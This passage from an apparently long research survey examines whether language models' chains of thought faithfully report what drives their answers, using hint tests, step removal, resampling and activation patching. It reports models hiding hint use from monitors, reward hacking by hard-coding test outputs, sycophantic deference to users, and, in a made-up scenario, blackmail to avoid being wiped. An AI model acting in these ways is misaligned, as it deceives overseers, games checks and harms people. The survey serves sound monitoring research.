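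How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on which text is checked. Many reasoning models write a long chain of thought and then a short answer for the user. In a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4 per cent of 10,506 influenced cases, the hint appeared in the thinking but not in the answer. A monitor who reads the thinking can therefore learn about the hint when a user who reads only the answer does not.

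Mayne and colleagues argue that stronger models will stop following planted hints, which would leave testers with no cases to study. That had not happened by October 2026, when Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All eleven followed a simple hint, an answer planted in a tag beside the question, even on questions they had shown they could answer correctly. GPT-5.5 followed the hint without mentioning it 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same option with no hint, the largest difference of any model. For two other models, the difference was only 3 points.

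The results differed for harder hints, which gave the answer as a sum such as (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. In this example, X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder after dividing by 4 is 2, and the hint points to option C. Most models rarely followed such a hint without showing the calculation. Opus 4.8 followed these hints often, but almost always openly. This fits Emmons and colleagues' 2025 argument that a model cannot hide its use of a hint if it has to work the hint out in writing. However, Dhoot and colleagues found that models often wrote out the calculation even when they could have done it silently, so some of the openness seems to be habit, which further training could change.

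### Incomplete or unfaithful?

An explanation that fails to mention a hint may only be incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) point out in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a model's computation is spread over a huge number of operations, so any account of it in a few sentences must leave things out. An explanation that omits the professor could still describe other reasoning the model used.

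They first reproduced the usual result. Across three small models, three datasets and three kinds of hint, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought behind switched answers failed to mention the hint. They then ran other tests on these supposedly unfaithful texts. In one, they replaced the entire chain of thought with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one setting. In another, they made the model unlearn single reasoning steps, and found that for Llama-3.2-3B at least half of the texts contained a step that mattered.

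These results are compatible with those of the hint test. Replacing the text with dots tests whether the answer depended on the text, while the hint test checks whether the text mentions a particular influence. An answer can depend on a text that omits that influence. The dots test also performed very unevenly on the same researchers' earlier benchmark with planted facts, so it is a weak basis for overruling another measure.

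Zaman and Srivastava's second argument uses repeated attempts. If a chain of thought omits the hint only because it is a short summary, other attempts at the same question should sometimes mention the hint. They generated 128 responses per question and, among the responses that followed the hint, estimated the chance that at least one in a group of k would mention it. For gemma-3-4b and the professor hint, this chance came close to 0.9 with 16 attempts. The other two small models stayed below 0.5. For hints in the question's metadata, or in black squares that marked the answer, extra attempts hardly raised the chance for any of the three models.

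A rising curve shows only that the model can mention the professor. If a model mentioned the hint in 13.4 per cent of attempts, independently and at random, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would also be 0.9. A user normally reads one response, which in this example would omit the professor 87 per cent of the time. The differences between hints are more informative, since they suggest that the model rarely mentions the other two kinds of hint at all.

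Another problem is that the language model Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of the hint was often wrong. Only 36 per cent of the texts it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31 per cent of the texts that did. They repeated the dots and unlearning tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

### How the reasoning carries a hint

The strongest part of Zaman and Srivastava's case is a causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect a hint has through the chain of thought from the effect it has directly on the answer. The researchers take two chains of thought, one that the model wrote without the hint and one that it wrote with the hint but that never mentions it. They then combine each text with a version of the question and measure the probability of the hinted answer:

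direct effect = p(hinted question, unhinted reasoning) − p(plain question, unhinted reasoning)

indirect effect = p(plain question, hinted reasoning) − p(plain question, unhinted reasoning)

Suppose the probability is 0.10 with the plain question and the unhinted reasoning. If adding only the hint raises it to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If swapping only the reasoning raises it to 0.60, the indirect effect is 0.50, and most of the hint's influence passes through reasoning that doesn't mention the hint.

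For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. Whether the direct or indirect effect was larger depended on the model and the task. The direct effect was usually larger with metadata hints, which give the answer outright, as it would be if the model had chosen the answer before writing a justification. For the black squares, the indirect effect was usually larger.

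Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, traced this influence sentence by sentence. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B each multiple-choice question 100 times with a professor's hint and 100 times without. They picked 40 questions on which the hint made the hinted wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they chose one chain of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that chain of thought, let it finish 100 times, and recorded how often it gave the hinted answer. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

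The more of the text Macar and colleagues transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, although the hint was gone. The rate usually climbed gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning". The hint seems to affect many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks where these models revise their reasoning, appeared 30 per cent less often with a hint.

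By the two tests, the hint was necessary for the model to write that text, but the text, once written, could produce the answer without the hint. That is good evidence against the view that the text is only a justification added afterwards. It is less clear how much of each text was due to the hint. If a question drew the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time without the hint and 50 per cent with it, most of the texts that reached that answer could have arisen anyway, and they too would lead a model towards it without the hint. Comparing them with texts written without the hint that ended in the same wrong answer would help show how much the hint contributed.

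A text can thus help produce an answer and still mislead its reader. If a chain of thought argues for B on scientific grounds, its reader will expect the model to choose B whatever the professor thinks.

### The factors an explanation should mention

Defenders of hint tests can accept that no explanation is complete and still object when one omits an important factor. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) agree that a chain of thought should not report every detail of the computation, and ask only that it state the key factors. This seems the best reply to the objection that hint tests show only that explanations are incomplete, because a professor's opinion that reversed the answer is a key factor.

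Their own test uses real features of the task instead of planted hints. In one dataset, a model diagnoses one of ten thyroid conditions from a patient's record. The researchers delete one item, such as the patient's sex, and compare how often the model still reaches the correct diagnosis. If it is correct at a rate p1 with the item and p0 without it, then the item influenced at least

(p1 − p0) / p1

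of the correct answers. This is the excess fraction from epidemiology, and the formula is the same as the one for PN. With rates of 0.60 and 0.45, for example, the item influenced at least a quarter of the correct answers, so at least a quarter of the chains of thought behind them should use it in their reasoning. The true share could be higher, since the item may also have contributed to answers that the model would have reached anyway, just as the gene deletion did in the case of GD3.

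For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24 per cent. Models often restated the whole record at the start of their chains of thought, but they almost never reasoned from either factor. The researchers counted only patients for whom the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought, so the chain of thought cannot have been a justification for an answer the model already had.

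Bürger and colleagues then inserted the missing item at the point where the reasoning had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7 per cent of the total effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have passed through the reasoning without being mentioned there. Zaman and Srivastava found the same for hints and counted it in favour of the chain of thought. But it is concerning for anyone who reads the reasoning to find out whether a patient's sex affects the diagnosis.

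Dhoot and colleagues found that models disclose difficult hints, but those models had to calculate the hint itself. Qwen3-8B needed its reasoning for the diagnosis as a whole, and a patient's sex can influence that reasoning without any step devoted to it, so the two results need not conflict. The test covered only models of up to 31 billion parameters, and it would give a perfect score to a chain of thought that claimed to use every item in the record.

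Omitted factors are not always socially sensitive. Mayne and colleagues examined which features had changed when an explanation misled every model that used it to predict behaviour. In a task about incomes, such failures were about 1.4 times as likely when the changed features included education, and 1.25 times as likely when they included occupation. Changes in sex, race or age made no difference. The models seemed to have trouble describing how they used the most relevant features, rather than to be hiding bias.

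Training can make omissions more common. In an experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, a model learned through ordinary reinforcement learning that a hint was usually reliable. It followed wrong hints more and more often, but its chains of thought still rarely mentioned them. A monitor who read only the reasoning would have missed the shortcut. The paper calls this omission a failure of completeness.

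### Removing evidence from a forecast

Hints are artificial, and models may treat them differently from ordinary evidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events from a set of articles. They removed one article at a time and measured how far the forecast moved, making 1,303 comparisons over 354 questions. They also measured whether the wording of the chain of thought changed more than it normally does between runs on the same prompt.

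In 460 comparisons, the forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these (23 per cent), the reasoning did not change beyond the usual variation. Across all comparisons, the correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in the reasoning was only 0.215.

The 23 per cent is probably a rough figure. Each forecast was an average of three runs, so some movements of 5 points may have been due to chance, and the reasoning would not need to change in those cases. The measure of change compares words and characters, so it can also miss a small but important edit, such as changing "likely" to "unlikely". On the other hand, the test covers only articles whose removal moved the forecast. If two articles reported the same news, removing either one alone might have had no effect, and the researchers would not have counted either as influential.

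The model's reasoning was far more open when the researchers added evidence than when they removed it. When they inserted a misleading article, the model adopted and cited it on 81.2 per cent of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5 per cent. Sarfati and colleagues warn that the rates from the insertion and removal tests have different denominators. The measures also differ, since a judge looked for citations of the false article, whereas the removal test compared the wording of whole texts. Still, the contrast suggests that a model that readily discloses conspicuous planted evidence may be less open about ordinary evidence.

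The model's internal activity was more informative than its text. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to estimate whether a forecast was correct. Changes in the probe's estimate correlated with changes in the forecast at 0.565. In the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5 per cent of the time.

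### Training models to report what influenced them

Developers can also train a model to give better explanations. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain of thought if a second model can use it to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In the main version, the original question contains a hint and the changed one does not. To earn the reward, the chain of thought has to attribute the answer to the hint if and only if the hint was necessary. If it fails, the model rewrites it to state the hint's influence, and the researchers train on the new version.

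In one example, a user describes eating their husband's last doughnut, asks whether this was morally unacceptable, and adds that they think it was not. Before training, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the user's opinion in its reasoning but not the opinion's influence on its answer. It answered no, with the explanation that the offence was minor. After training, it reasoned that it would normally answer yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The training made the explanation more faithful, but the model still deferred to the user.

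On a set of logic questions, the second model detected 87 per cent of hint-driven answers, up from 12 per cent, with false alarms in fewer than 3 per cent of the other cases. Training worked much better than telling the models to be faithful, and its effect carried over to kinds of hint not used in training. It usually lowered accuracy by one or two points.

The gains were much smaller when the changed questions had nothing to do with hints. Hase and Potts also trained models on questions that asked for the least instead of the most, or asked about a different substance. Across four datasets, the second model's predictions improved by about two points, and in two of those datasets the improvement came from answers becoming easier to predict without reading the reasoning. Training on hints did not improve predictions for these general changes, which suggests that the models had learned to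 report one kind of influence more than to describe their decisions in general.

They also learned little about reporting evidence against an answer. On a score that rewards correct detections and penalises false alarms, Qwen3-235B rose from 34 to 72 per cent for hints that favoured an option, but only from 53 to 57 per cent for hints that counted against one, such as a comment that marked it as incorrect. Hints against an option changed the model's answer almost as often as hints in favour of one.

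## Testing the steps of a written chain of thought

A chain of thought can help cause an answer as well as explain it. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token is computed from all the text before it, including the model's reasoning. Hint tests check whether that reasoning mentions a known influence, but to learn whether the answer depended on the reasoning, a tester has to change the reasoning.

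The tester can change the whole chain or a single step, with different results. Suppose a farm fills 12 boxes with 6 eggs each, 5 eggs break, and a model has to say how many are left. It writes:

1. Twelve boxes of six make 72 eggs.
2. Five break, so 72 − 5 = 67 are left.
3. The answer is 67.

Suppose also that the model usually gets such problems wrong when it has to answer immediately. The whole chain is then necessary, but no single sentence is. Without sentence 1, 72 still appears in sentence 2. Without sentence 2, sentence 3 still gives the answer, and without sentence 3, the model can copy the 67 from sentence 2. The multiplication and the subtraction are joint causes of the answer, but the sentences that report them are largely redundant because they repeat each other's results.

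### Changing the whole chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains of thought averaged four sentences. Many later tests build on the four edits they used:

- *Truncation* cuts the chain off after some number of sentences, or before the first, and asks for the answer.
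- *Adding a mistake* replaces one sentence with a wrong version and lets the model continue from there.
- *Filler* replaces the chain with dots.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords the beginning of the chain and lets the model continue.

Truncating the chain or adding mistakes to it tests whether the reasoning is post hoc, meaning the model wrote it after the answer was already settled. Replacing the chain with filler tests whether it helps only because longer text gives the model more computation. Paraphrasing the chain tests whether its exact wording carries hidden information. Filler did not raise accuracy and paraphrasing hardly changed it, so neither extra computation nor information hidden in the wording seemed to explain the benefit of reasoning.

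The effect of truncation varied widely between sets of questions. On more than 60 per cent of algebra problems, the model gave a different answer with the full chain than with no reasoning. On three sets of science questions, the figure was less than 10 per cent. How often answers changed had little to do with how much reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 point, but truncation changed answers more than on any other set except algebra. Reasoning can make some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, so comparing accuracy with and without a chain can miss much of its effect.

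On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the largest model's. In a separate test with sums, answers depended less on the reasoning as the models got larger and the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models often reason less faithfully, though they acknowledge that post hoc reasoning can still be faithful. But a larger model may have two ways to reach the answer, one of which needs no written reasoning. The more problems a model can solve without written reasoning, the less often the whole chain will be necessary, whether or not it is faithful.

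The end of a chain needs special care. Lanham and colleagues note that the model almost always states its answer there, so they paraphrased only the beginning. If truncation changes an answer only when it removes the last sentence, the model may just have lost the written answer. That sentence would also nearly always pass a retention test.

### Information that bypasses the chain

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* treats a chain of thought as a channel between the prompt P and the answer A. If the chain C is faithful, the information that determines the answer passes from P to C to A. In an unfaithful chain, some of it goes straight from P to A. The paper sets three requirements:

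- *Sufficiency*: someone who reads only C has little uncertainty about A.
- *Completeness*: once C is known, P gives almost no further information about A.
- *Necessity*: A depends causally on C, so changing C can change A.

Sufficiency has a weaker meaning here than in the retention test. The researchers measure it by how confidently a separate model predicts the answer from the chain. A chain that ends with "the answer is C" would score very high, even if the model had selected C before writing the chain. Completeness is closer to the retention test because its main measures compare the answer from the chain alone with the answer from the chain and prompt together.

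To measure completeness and necessity, the researchers block the model's attention to part of the text while it answers. They then calculate how far the probabilities of the possible answers move, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(a) is the original probability of answer a, and q(a) is its probability after the change, then

KL divergence = the sum over all answers of p(a) × log[p(a) / q(a)]

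The divergence is zero if blocking the chain leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose the model gives one of two options a probability of 0.90 when it can use both the prompt and the chain. If blocking the chain lowers this to 0.50, the divergence is 0.37 (with natural logarithms), and the chain looks necessary. If it lowers the probability only to 0.85, the divergence is 0.01.

This necessity measure ranked two models in the wrong order. On questions where a hint had changed the model's answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3 per cent, yet the measure gave DeepSeek's chains higher necessity scores. The paper attributes this to an unidentified bias in the measure.

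Redundancy is one possible cause. Blocking the chain leaves the hint in the prompt, so a model that had openly discussed the hint could still follow it. Its answer would hardly change, and its honest reasoning would look unnecessary.

The necessity measure that ranked the models correctly calculates how much a tiny change to each token would affect the answer, and what share of this sensitivity comes from tokens in the chain. However, with only two models, a random ranking would be correct half the time.

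An experiment that trained models to repair faulty code adds some support. The models were rewarded for passing a few visible tests, and they often cheated by writing a table of the expected outputs. After ordinary training, their chains of thought almost never showed this plan. The experiment tested four changes to the training, each designed to make the answer depend more on the chain. With three of them, the models still cheated, but their chains showed the plan much more often, so a monitor could see it. The same three changes also made the answer less directly sensitive to the prompt.

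### Removing or keeping one sentence

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* applies the removal and retention tests to one sentence at a time. The researchers asked 16 models to solve problems step by step, on up to six tasks each. Necessity is the share of sentences that pass the removal test, and sufficiency is the share that pass the retention test. The overall score is

necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

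A highly sufficient sentence therefore lowers the score, whereas a highly sufficient rationale does well in DeYoung and colleagues' system. A rationale is supposed to be the complete basis for an output, so it should be enough by itself, but a step is supposed to be one part of an argument. If the argument needs all its parts, removing any of them should change the answer, and no part should be enough alone. The score is therefore high for steps that are joint causes and low for redundant steps, including those in the egg problem, where removing any one sentence left the answer unchanged.

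Results on school mathematics problems ranged from almost zero to 0.86:

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% | 88.7% | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 91.3% | 5.7% | 0.861 |

Kimi-K2.5 is the most puzzling case. It solved 2 per cent of the problems when it had to answer directly and 96 per cent when it could reason first. The chain as a whole seems necessary, yet removing a sentence changed the answer only 1.4 per cent of the time. The paper calls this "scaffolding" and concludes that people can trust such a model's answers but not its explanations.

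The prompts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that Kimi may have solved the problem again. Kimi wrote the original sentences before its answer, when told to solve the problem step by step. The tests paste the remaining sentences into a new prompt that still contains the problem, instead of resuming the original reply. The researchers take the last number in the new reply as the answer, so a fresh solution would count. That would explain how almost any one sentence could raise Kimi's success from 2 per cent to about 90 per cent.

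The problem has to stay in the prompt, but the test lacks a comparison with the same prompt without any sentences from the chain. If Kimi still gave its original answer 90 per cent of the time, the sentence would have contributed nothing. The direct prompt can't replace this comparison because it asks for an answer without reasoning.

Some of the other figures are hard to believe. When Kimi had to say directly whether a film review was positive or negative, it was right 3 per cent of the time, and it scored 0 per cent in each of three further formats. Guessing would be right about half the time, so missing or unreadable answers seem a more likely explanation than the researchers' conclusion that the model cannot answer without reasoning. Such answers could also have lowered Kimi's direct score in mathematics.

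The same fault could explain o4-mini's high necessity scores. On film reviews, its sentences scored 88.3 per cent for necessity and 1.6 per cent for sufficiency. The sufficiency prompt includes the whole review and there are only two labels, so even a guess should match the original answer about half the time. An empty or misread reply would count as a changed answer, which raises necessity and lowers sufficiency. The paper reports such an error for Claude Opus on news topics. After the researchers corrected the program that extracts the answers, Claude's necessity fell from 73 to 3.5 per cent and its accuracy rose from 27 to 86 per cent.

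The paper credits reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks for the high scores of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. It classifies Grok-4's reasoning mode as a model without such training, but Grok-4's developer has not said how it was trained. The researchers based this classification on the model's behaviour, so its low score is not independent evidence for their theory.

### Low necessity and redundant steps

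The researchers anticipate the objection that steps with low necessity may just be redundant. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity is at most 1/k. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1 per cent on film reviews. According to the paper, redundancy could explain this only if the model had at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd.

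If necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1,000 and could be as low as two. Removing a step from one of two independent routes leaves the other intact, so necessity could be zero. Ben's refusal, for example, had only two grounds, and removing any one condition changed nothing. A low score is therefore compatible with ordinary redundancy, and a tester needs other evidence to tell redundant steps from idle ones.

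An experiment in the same paper fits the redundancy explanation. The researchers wrote some reviews with a single cue and others with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For Claude Opus, necessity rose from 3 per cent with a single cue to 35 per cent with conflicting cues. It rose from 8 to 28 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18 to 30 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. When a review has only one cue, every step is likely to repeat it, so no single step is needed. The models may have used their reasoning in much the same way in both cases.

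In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) found similarly low necessity in medicine. They gave 100 exam questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and blanked out one reasoning step at a time. About 10 per cent of the removals changed the answer. However, they describe removing each step "from the original question", so it is unclear whether they blanked out the model's reasoning or the facts it referred to. Removing a fact would test whether a factor in the input was necessary, as in Bürger and colleagues' work on thyroid patients.

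Removing steps lowered average accuracy by 1 to 5 points across the three models, so it did more harm than good. The paper also reports that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. GPT-5 got 92 questions right and eight wrong, so each corrected answer had a large effect on the first share.

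### Pruning steps with PN and PS

Steps with low necessity can be cut to shorten a model's reasoning. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapt Tian and Pearl's probabilities of sufficiency (PS) and necessity (PN) for this purpose. They define PS for the whole chain, as the probability that inserting it would turn a wrong answer into the correct one. They define PN for a single step, as the probability that the model would no longer reach the correct answer if a faulty step replaced that one and the model rewrote everything after it.

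In practice, they set PS to 1 if the chain leads to the correct answer and to 0 if it does not. If the chain passes, they replace each step in turn and have a model write several new continuations, which must not repeat the original content. Another model scores each continuation from 0 to 1 for correctness and coherence. A step's estimate is 1 minus the average score. For example, if four of five continuations scored 1 and the other scored 0, the estimate would be 0.2. They drop steps whose estimates fall below a chosen threshold.

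With one version of this method, chains for school mathematics problems shrank from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0, and accuracy rose from 90 to 97 per cent. Chains for harder problems shrank from 9.2 steps to 5.1. For competition problems, the average fell only from 12.5 to 12.3, so nearly every step seemed to be needed. The method uses the correct answers to decide which steps to keep, which may explain some of the gain in accuracy.

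These results concern efficient reasoning more than faithful explanation. Yu and colleagues define both probabilities in terms of the correct answer, so the method cannot identify the step that led a model to a wrong answer. The shortened chain is also a new text. The model gave its original answer after eight steps, and some of the six steps the method removed may have influenced that answer, even though the model could have reached it without them.

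### Letting the model continue

A tester can stop the model just before a sentence and let it continue from there many times, instead of pasting an edited chain into a new prompt. This is called *resampling*. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared resampling with the older method of making the model answer immediately. The comparison used 20 chains of thought by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten difficult mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each.

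One study compared two ways of measuring how much each sentence affects the final answer. For the older method, the researchers interrupted the model before and after each sentence, forced it to give a final answer 100 times, and measured how much the distribution of answers changed. Calculations had the largest effect. For the second method, resampling, they let the model reason to the end 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from the point just before it. They counted only the runs in which the model's replacement sentence differed in meaning from the original. By this measure, the most important sentences were plans and expressions of doubt, such as a decision to go back and check.

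The two methods disagree because only resampling lets the model redo the missing step. In the egg problem, forcing an answer before "72 − 5 = 67" leaves the model without a result it needs. Resampling from the same point lets it do the subtraction anyway, so the sentence seems to matter little. A plan can determine which calculations follow, so those calculations have little influence of their own when the model is free to continue.

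Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence and measured the effect on each later sentence. The results had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers expected some difference, because blocking attention measures direct effects and resampling includes indirect ones. Even so, a claim that one sentence depends on another should be reported with a description of the test used.

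Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use resampling to find the steps that made the model's final answer more or less likely. They define a step's importance as

P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing before the step)

The sign shows whether the step moved the model towards its answer or away from it, which the KL divergence does not. In one chain, the model twice suspected an error in a geometry problem, in two sentences that look almost equally important to a reader. The first time, it proposed checking the set-up, and the probability of its eventual answer did not change. The second time, it questioned the coordinates of point A and found a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52 to 94 per cent.

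Such steps are rare. In mathematics problems solved by Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode, only about 1.8 per cent of steps changed the probability by clearly more than 10 points, and the share was even lower with thinking mode on. The other steps could still be logically necessary. In an example from Du and colleagues, a model evaluating a logical expression would reach the correct answer from any point in its reasoning. A step that works out part of the expression therefore has an importance of zero, even though a different result at that step might have led to a wrong answer.

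With thinking mode on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses in which the correct answer was likely from the first step to the last rose from 24 to 61 per cent. Du and colleagues describe these problems as "effectively solved before the response begins", but the probability at the first step comes from letting the model reason all the way to the end. A high value means that the model reliably reaches the answer by reasoning. It does not show that the model could answer without reasoning, so the whole chain can be necessary even when no single step changes the probability of a correct answer.

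Resampling can also show that a sentence only announces a decision. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job. When its reasoning contained "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was no 99 per cent of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. By contrast, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the chance of a yes by 1 to 8 percentage points, depending on the CV. A tester who kept only "Therefore, the answer is no" would still find it highly sufficient.

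### Content that comes back

Removing a sentence once does not stop the model from writing the same thing later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's *resilience*, the number of rounds of resampling it takes before the content stops reappearing. In each round, they resample from the sentence, search the new text for a close match, and start the next round from any match they find. They also measure the effect of *full absence* by comparing the original outcomes only with continuations in which the content never reappears.

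They used this method to study why models blackmail people. In a made-up scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and will wipe the model at 5 pm. Some models threaten to expose him, and their reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models and resampled every sentence 100 times.

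Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, usually disappearing after one to four rounds. Removing them completely changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome with a probability of 50 per cent, that would be a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that made a plan had a larger effect. When the researchers did not check whether removed content came back, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important.

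Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and do not claim that self-preservation played no part. The emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout, so the model could respond to the threat without stating a wish to survive. The test therefore shows that the statements had little effect, but it does not show the same of the motive. The larger effect of plans also results partly from the method, because a continuation that never contains a plan to threaten Kyle will rarely end in a threat to him.

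### Handwritten and resampled edits

A tester who inserts a new sentence has to decide where to get it. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. They wrote some by hand or took them from other chains. They got others by resampling the model at the insertion point until it wrote a sentence with the intended meaning.

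Handwritten and borrowed sentences hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The researchers think models often ignore or correct a sentence they would not have written themselves. If so, edits like the mistakes Lanham and colleagues added could make a chain look less necessary than it is. However, a resampled sentence also fits the details of the situation better, so it may be more specific than a stock phrase such as "But is that ethical?".

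The immediate effects on the reasoning were less clear-cut, and in mathematics they partly reversed:

| Task | Sentence | No immediate effect | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | Handwritten | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing | Resampled | 7.1% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | Handwritten | 9.2% | 64.7% |
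| Mathematics | Resampled | 32.3% | 55.1% |

Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Resampling is therefore not always the more sensitive test, and it takes far more compute, since every sentence may need 100 continuations.

### Editing the text and patching the activations

All these tests change the text the model reads. A tester with access to the model's internals can instead change its *activations*, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Copying activations from one run into another is called *patching*.

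*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares the two approaches on chains of made-up facts. Suppose a prompt says that the guard of Dax is Wug, the owner of Wug is Tob, and the owner of Fep is Lim, then asks for the owner of Dax's guard. The model writes "Wug" as its first step and then answers "Tob". If the first step had been "Fep", the answer should be "Lim".

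The researchers edit the text by replacing "Wug" with "Fep" in the model's reasoning and letting the model continue. They patch the model by leaving "Wug" in place but overwriting its activations at one layer with those from a run in which the model wrote "Fep". In both cases, they count a step as used only if the answer changes to the predicted one. This is stricter than an ordinary removal test, which counts any change, even one that happens because the edit is odd.

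With Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the predicted answer for 88.2 per cent of steps, compared with 76.9 per cent for patching and 11.3 per cent for patching a random position in the text. Among steps tested with both methods, 111 passed only the text test and 14 passed only the patching test. The gap between the methods' success rates was 20.2 points on two-step problems and 6.6 points on six-step problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate faithfulness, especially on easy problems.

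The patching score may instead be too low. When the researchers patched the underlying fact in the prompt, which the correct answer must depend on, they got the predicted answer in only 83 per cent of cases, so patching evidently misses some real dependence. Patching changes the word only from one layer onwards, while a text edit changes it at every layer. The two methods differ by about 11 points on this task, but that gap does not establish which is closer to the truth.

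The results also varied with model size. The patching score for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75 and 79 per cent however many steps a problem had, but for Qwen3-1.7B it fell from 68.4 per cent with two steps to 29.7 per cent with six. Lanham and colleagues had found that answers depend more on written reasoning when the task is harder. The smaller Qwen model showed the opposite, perhaps because it lost track of its own steps. The researchers tested it only on the 120 of 250 problems for which it produced a correct and properly formatted answer.

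Patching can also serve as a retention test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) runs a model twice on the same question, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. It copies the activations of a single reasoning token into the second run, just before the answer, and checks whether the model now answers correctly. It includes chains that ended in a wrong answer, since an activation from such a chain can still lead to the right one.

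## Telling redundant causes from reasons that did nothing

When a tester removes a stated reason and the output stays the same, either the reason did nothing or another cause produced the output in its place. Kimi-K2.5's answer stayed the same after almost every removal of a single reasoning step, which fits either explanation. To find out which is right, the tester also has to remove the other suspected cause.

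### Four runs of the model

R is the stated reason, and Q is its rival, the suspected replacement. The tester runs the model with both present, with only R removed, with only Q removed, and with both removed. Below, 1 means the model gives its original output, and 0 means it gives a different one.

| Both present | R removed | Q removed | Both removed | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Redundant causes: either is enough |
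| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Joint causes: the output needs both |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Only R matters |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Only Q matters |

If R fails the removal test, removing Q while keeping R shows whether R is a redundant cause or did nothing. The output stays the same if R can replace Q and changes if R did nothing.

The lender's rule gives all four patterns, and one more:

| Applicant | R | Q | Result |
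|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Low income and large loan | Recent default and short history | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Ana | Low income | Large loan | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Ana | Low income and large loan | Green front door | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Ana | Green front door | Low income and large loan | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Ben | Low income | Large loan | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Ben | Low income | Recent default | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

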